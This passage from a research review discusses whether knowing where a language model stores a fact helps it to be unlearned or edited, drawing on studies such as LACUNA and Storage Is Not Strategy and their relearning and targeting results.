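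The relearning result comes from only one task, because on the others the models relearned too easily or hardly at all under every method. When the researchers changed all the athletes of one sport together, most methods performed about equally. Still, these results suggest that the negative finding in GPT-J depends partly on how success is measured. An edit can get a good rewrite score by overriding the old answer, since the score measures whether the new answer appears. Relearning tests whether the old answer is still there.

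In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) controlled where information was stored, so they did not have to infer its location. They trained models on personal details of invented people, restricting the updates from each group of people to its own random 5% of the eligible weights. They then scored how well unlearning methods targeted the right weights, with 0.5 for indiscriminate changes and 1 for perfect targeting. For email addresses in the 1-billion-parameter model, the most precise existing method suppressed the addresses well but scored 0.515.

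A simple method given the true location scored 0.915. After further fine-tuning on other people's details, it also leaked the fewest forgotten addresses, but the best existing method resisted this attack equally well for phone numbers and driver's licences. The comparison changes the unlearning objective as well as the location, and ordinary training may not confine facts to a small set of weights. Patching whole layers could not have found these locations, because the chosen weights are scattered through most of the model.

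### A known location that does not help

Knowing where a fact is stored does not always help in choosing where to edit it. In *Storage Is Not Strategy*, Qian, Hong and colleagues (2026) inserted invented facts into a 7-billion-parameter model through either its original weights or a LoRA adapter, a small set of added weights. A storage score distinguished the two sites almost perfectly (0.981, where 0.5 is chance). But when the researchers tried to make the model forget each of 36 facts, updating the adapter worked better for 35 of them, and the better site matched the storage site for only 17 of the 36. As with the fixed layers that suited most edits, one site was better almost regardless of where the fact was stored.

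In a separate unlearning test, they also compared ways of choosing which MLP weights to update. They scored each method by the amount forgotten minus the damage to other abilities. Random selection scored 0.025 higher than selection by activation patching with one unlearning objective and 0.091 higher with another. The score does not measure relearning, so the comparison does not show whether choosing weights by patching would have made the forgetting last longer.

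Researchers still use localization for unlearning. *ZeroUnlearn* (2026) chooses its target layers by causal tracing on 1,000 prompts. *Forgetting That Sticks* (2026), which aims for unlearning that survives weight compression, scores connections with a gradient method and selects the ten MLP layers whose incoming connections score highest. Layers 29 to 31, near the output, dominate its ranking. The paper treats this as agreement with Meng and colleagues, but their tracing pointed to the middle layers. If Guo and colleagues are right about extraction, a high score near the output could come from components that express the fact rather than supply it. Comparing these layers with a random set of the same size, and then trying to retrain the model on the forgotten facts, would help to show which kind of component the method had found.
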